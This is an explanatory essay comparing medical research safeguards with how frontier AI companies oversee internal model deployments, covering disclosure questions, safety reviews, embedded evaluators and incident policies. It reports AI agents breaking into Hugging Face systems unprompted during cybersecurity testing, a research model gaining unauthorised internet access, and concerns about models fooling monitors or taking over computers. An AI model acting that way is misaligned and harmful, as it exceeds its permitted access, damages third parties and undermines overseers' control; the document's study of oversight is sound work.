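Regulators can't ask about a system that they don't know exists. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions that companies should answer about their internal models:

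- **Capabilities.** How is the model related to public ones, and how does it score on tests of AI research and programming?
- **Use.** What tasks does it do, how long does it work without a person steering it, and what share of changes to training systems does a human expert review?
- **Safeguards.** How does the company monitor the model, and has it tried to get the model to fool the monitors?
- **Governance.** Roughly how many employees have access, how senior are they, which uses are forbidden, and how do staff report incidents?

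Companies would have reasons to object. Disclosing the share of computing power used for internal models could reveal a company's research strategy and push rivals to speed up their own work. A detailed description of the monitoring could help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that companies would still face the embarrassment of admitting to a practice that regulators find alarming.

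Outside scrutiny can be worth the effort. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Most of their questions concern what a model might do to the company or the world. They define internal models as those that do privileged work, such as AI research, evaluation or maintenance of important infrastructure. A storytelling prototype in an employee's home wouldn't count, and none of the questions are about the testers' wellbeing.

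A company could add that information without revealing how a model works. It could report how many people tested a system and for how long, whether any were under 18, whether a manager had asked them to take part, and what problems they reported. Outsiders could also use these numbers to calculate which rates of harm a trial with no reported harm had ruled out.

### Where the medical comparison breaks

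Medicine's safeguards mostly protect the person who takes the drug. That is usually enough, because a self-experimenter mainly risks her own body.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, AI agents the company was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

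A staff member can't accept a risk on behalf of another company. An ethics board that considered only the people running such a test might see nothing wrong with it. The closer medical comparison is a laboratory that works with a dangerous germ. The laboratory must contain the germ as well as get consent from the volunteers who handle it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months similar but more capable agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging while companies are still building their systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also acknowledges that internal testing becomes riskier as models grow more capable.

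The comparison also fails because AI models can change during testing. A drug stays the same throughout its trial, so a board can approve it once and check any later changes to the plan. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems, with no obvious moment for a new review. An approval could therefore be out of date within weeks. Employees may also get versions with fewer safeguards than the public will, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request.

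In some respects AI is easier to test safely than a drug. A company can record every conversation with a model and switch the model off for everyone at once, while a doctor cannot record every effect of a pill. In September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research model had gained unauthorised internet access, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

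### OpenAI's review before each stage

The policy OpenAI published in November 2026 requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. Before staff get the model, OpenAI adds the same filters that the public version will have, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. By default, employees who use OpenAI's coding agent must let an automatic reviewer check risky actions.

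Staff use now has its own checkpoint, which fills part of the gap that Kwon and Casper describe. But unlike an ethics board, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no outside member, and under the *Preparedness Framework* top management doesn't have to follow its advice. The board committee that oversees these decisions is more independent of management, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company. Outsiders test the most capable models in the final stage, after employees have started using them.

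The review also assesses whether a model is safe enough to let out of its sealed environment. This is the right check for protecting Hugging Face, but it doesn't establish whether an employee felt free to decline or whether her son should have been using the model.

The policy on incidents is more promising for testers. OpenAI says it will investigate failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm, and disclose them when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements. The policy would be better if someone outside the company settled them.

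OpenAI has sometimes accepted delays. Besides pausing staff access to its long-running model, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It said it was still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation.

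### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give independent evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to providing this access without waiting for a law to require it.

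In November Amodei went further with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which makes embedded evaluators one of five elements of proposed legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to slow the most advanced development. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. That liability would matter to a tester's family, because a law about catastrophes would do little for an injured child.

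Anthropic has an interest in rules that its competitors must also follow, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of trying to capture its regulators. The proposal still has to be judged on its merits, and its main advantage is that a resident evaluator could see what happens between formal reviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI and elsewhere, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments should cover at least the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on them and the alignment of the models.

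OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the assessors, including conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but critics told NPR that the pilot falls well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could see OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

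OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits are reasonable in a pilot, and unrestricted access to Slack would expose much that has nothing to do with safety. But the restriction on conversations is a significant drawback, because much of what outsiders later learned about the warnings in the staff trials of Bard and GPT-4o came from employees' messages and interviews.

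Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the bodies that oversee safety there. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before, which included drawing on independent safety organisations. The letter gives only their side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If they are right about the fear, testers may be less likely to tell an outsider that something felt off.

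### Medicine's devices and what AI companies do

Medicine developed its safeguards over decades, often after people had died or been abused. The table compares them with what AI companies are publicly known to do and lists objections companies could raise about speed and secrecy.

Those objections are stronger against some safeguards than others. Sending every version of a model to an outside board could slow development badly, especially at a company that allows nine days for a safety assessment, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A conversation between an employee's child and someone other than the parent, like the one a consent monitor has at Oregon State University, would take perhaps half an hour and need not reveal anything about how the model works.

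| Device in medicine | What AI companies are known to do | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ethics board with an outside member approves the study first | OpenAI requires an internal safety review before staff use and before release | Each new version could wait weeks for a decision | An outside member would learn about unreleased models |
| Someone independent asks a dependent person for consent | Google's commuters and iRobot's testers signed agreements, but no company is known to use an independent recruiter | A manager could no longer start a trial with one email | Small, if the recruiter works elsewhere in the company |
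| A parent gives permission, the child assents, and a monitor may check | No known equivalent for developers' children | About half an hour per child | The family, and perhaps the monitor, would have to keep the prototype secret |
| A few people go first | OpenAI has limited early staff use and tried models with small groups of customers | Rare or slow harms need a longer wait | Small, since fewer people know about the system |
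| An independent committee watches for harm during the trial | OpenAI monitors staff use itself and has begun a pilot with outside assessors | Staff must spend time answering questions | Assessors could see research plans and private messages |
| A stopping rule says when to halt | OpenAI has paused staff access and can halt research models quickly, but has published no threshold for harm to testers | A false alarm could stop useful work for days | A published threshold could reveal what the company is worried about |
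| People with a conflicting interest disclose it or step aside | OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors cover conflicts, but no such rule is known for staff who judge a release | The people who know the model best might have to step aside | Employees would have to reveal shareholdings to colleagues |
| Researchers register the trial and report the results | Companies publish test results at release, and large developers send confidential summaries to California | Someone has to keep records and write them up | Rivals could learn about a model months early, a risk that Charnock and colleagues would reduce with delayed or private reports |
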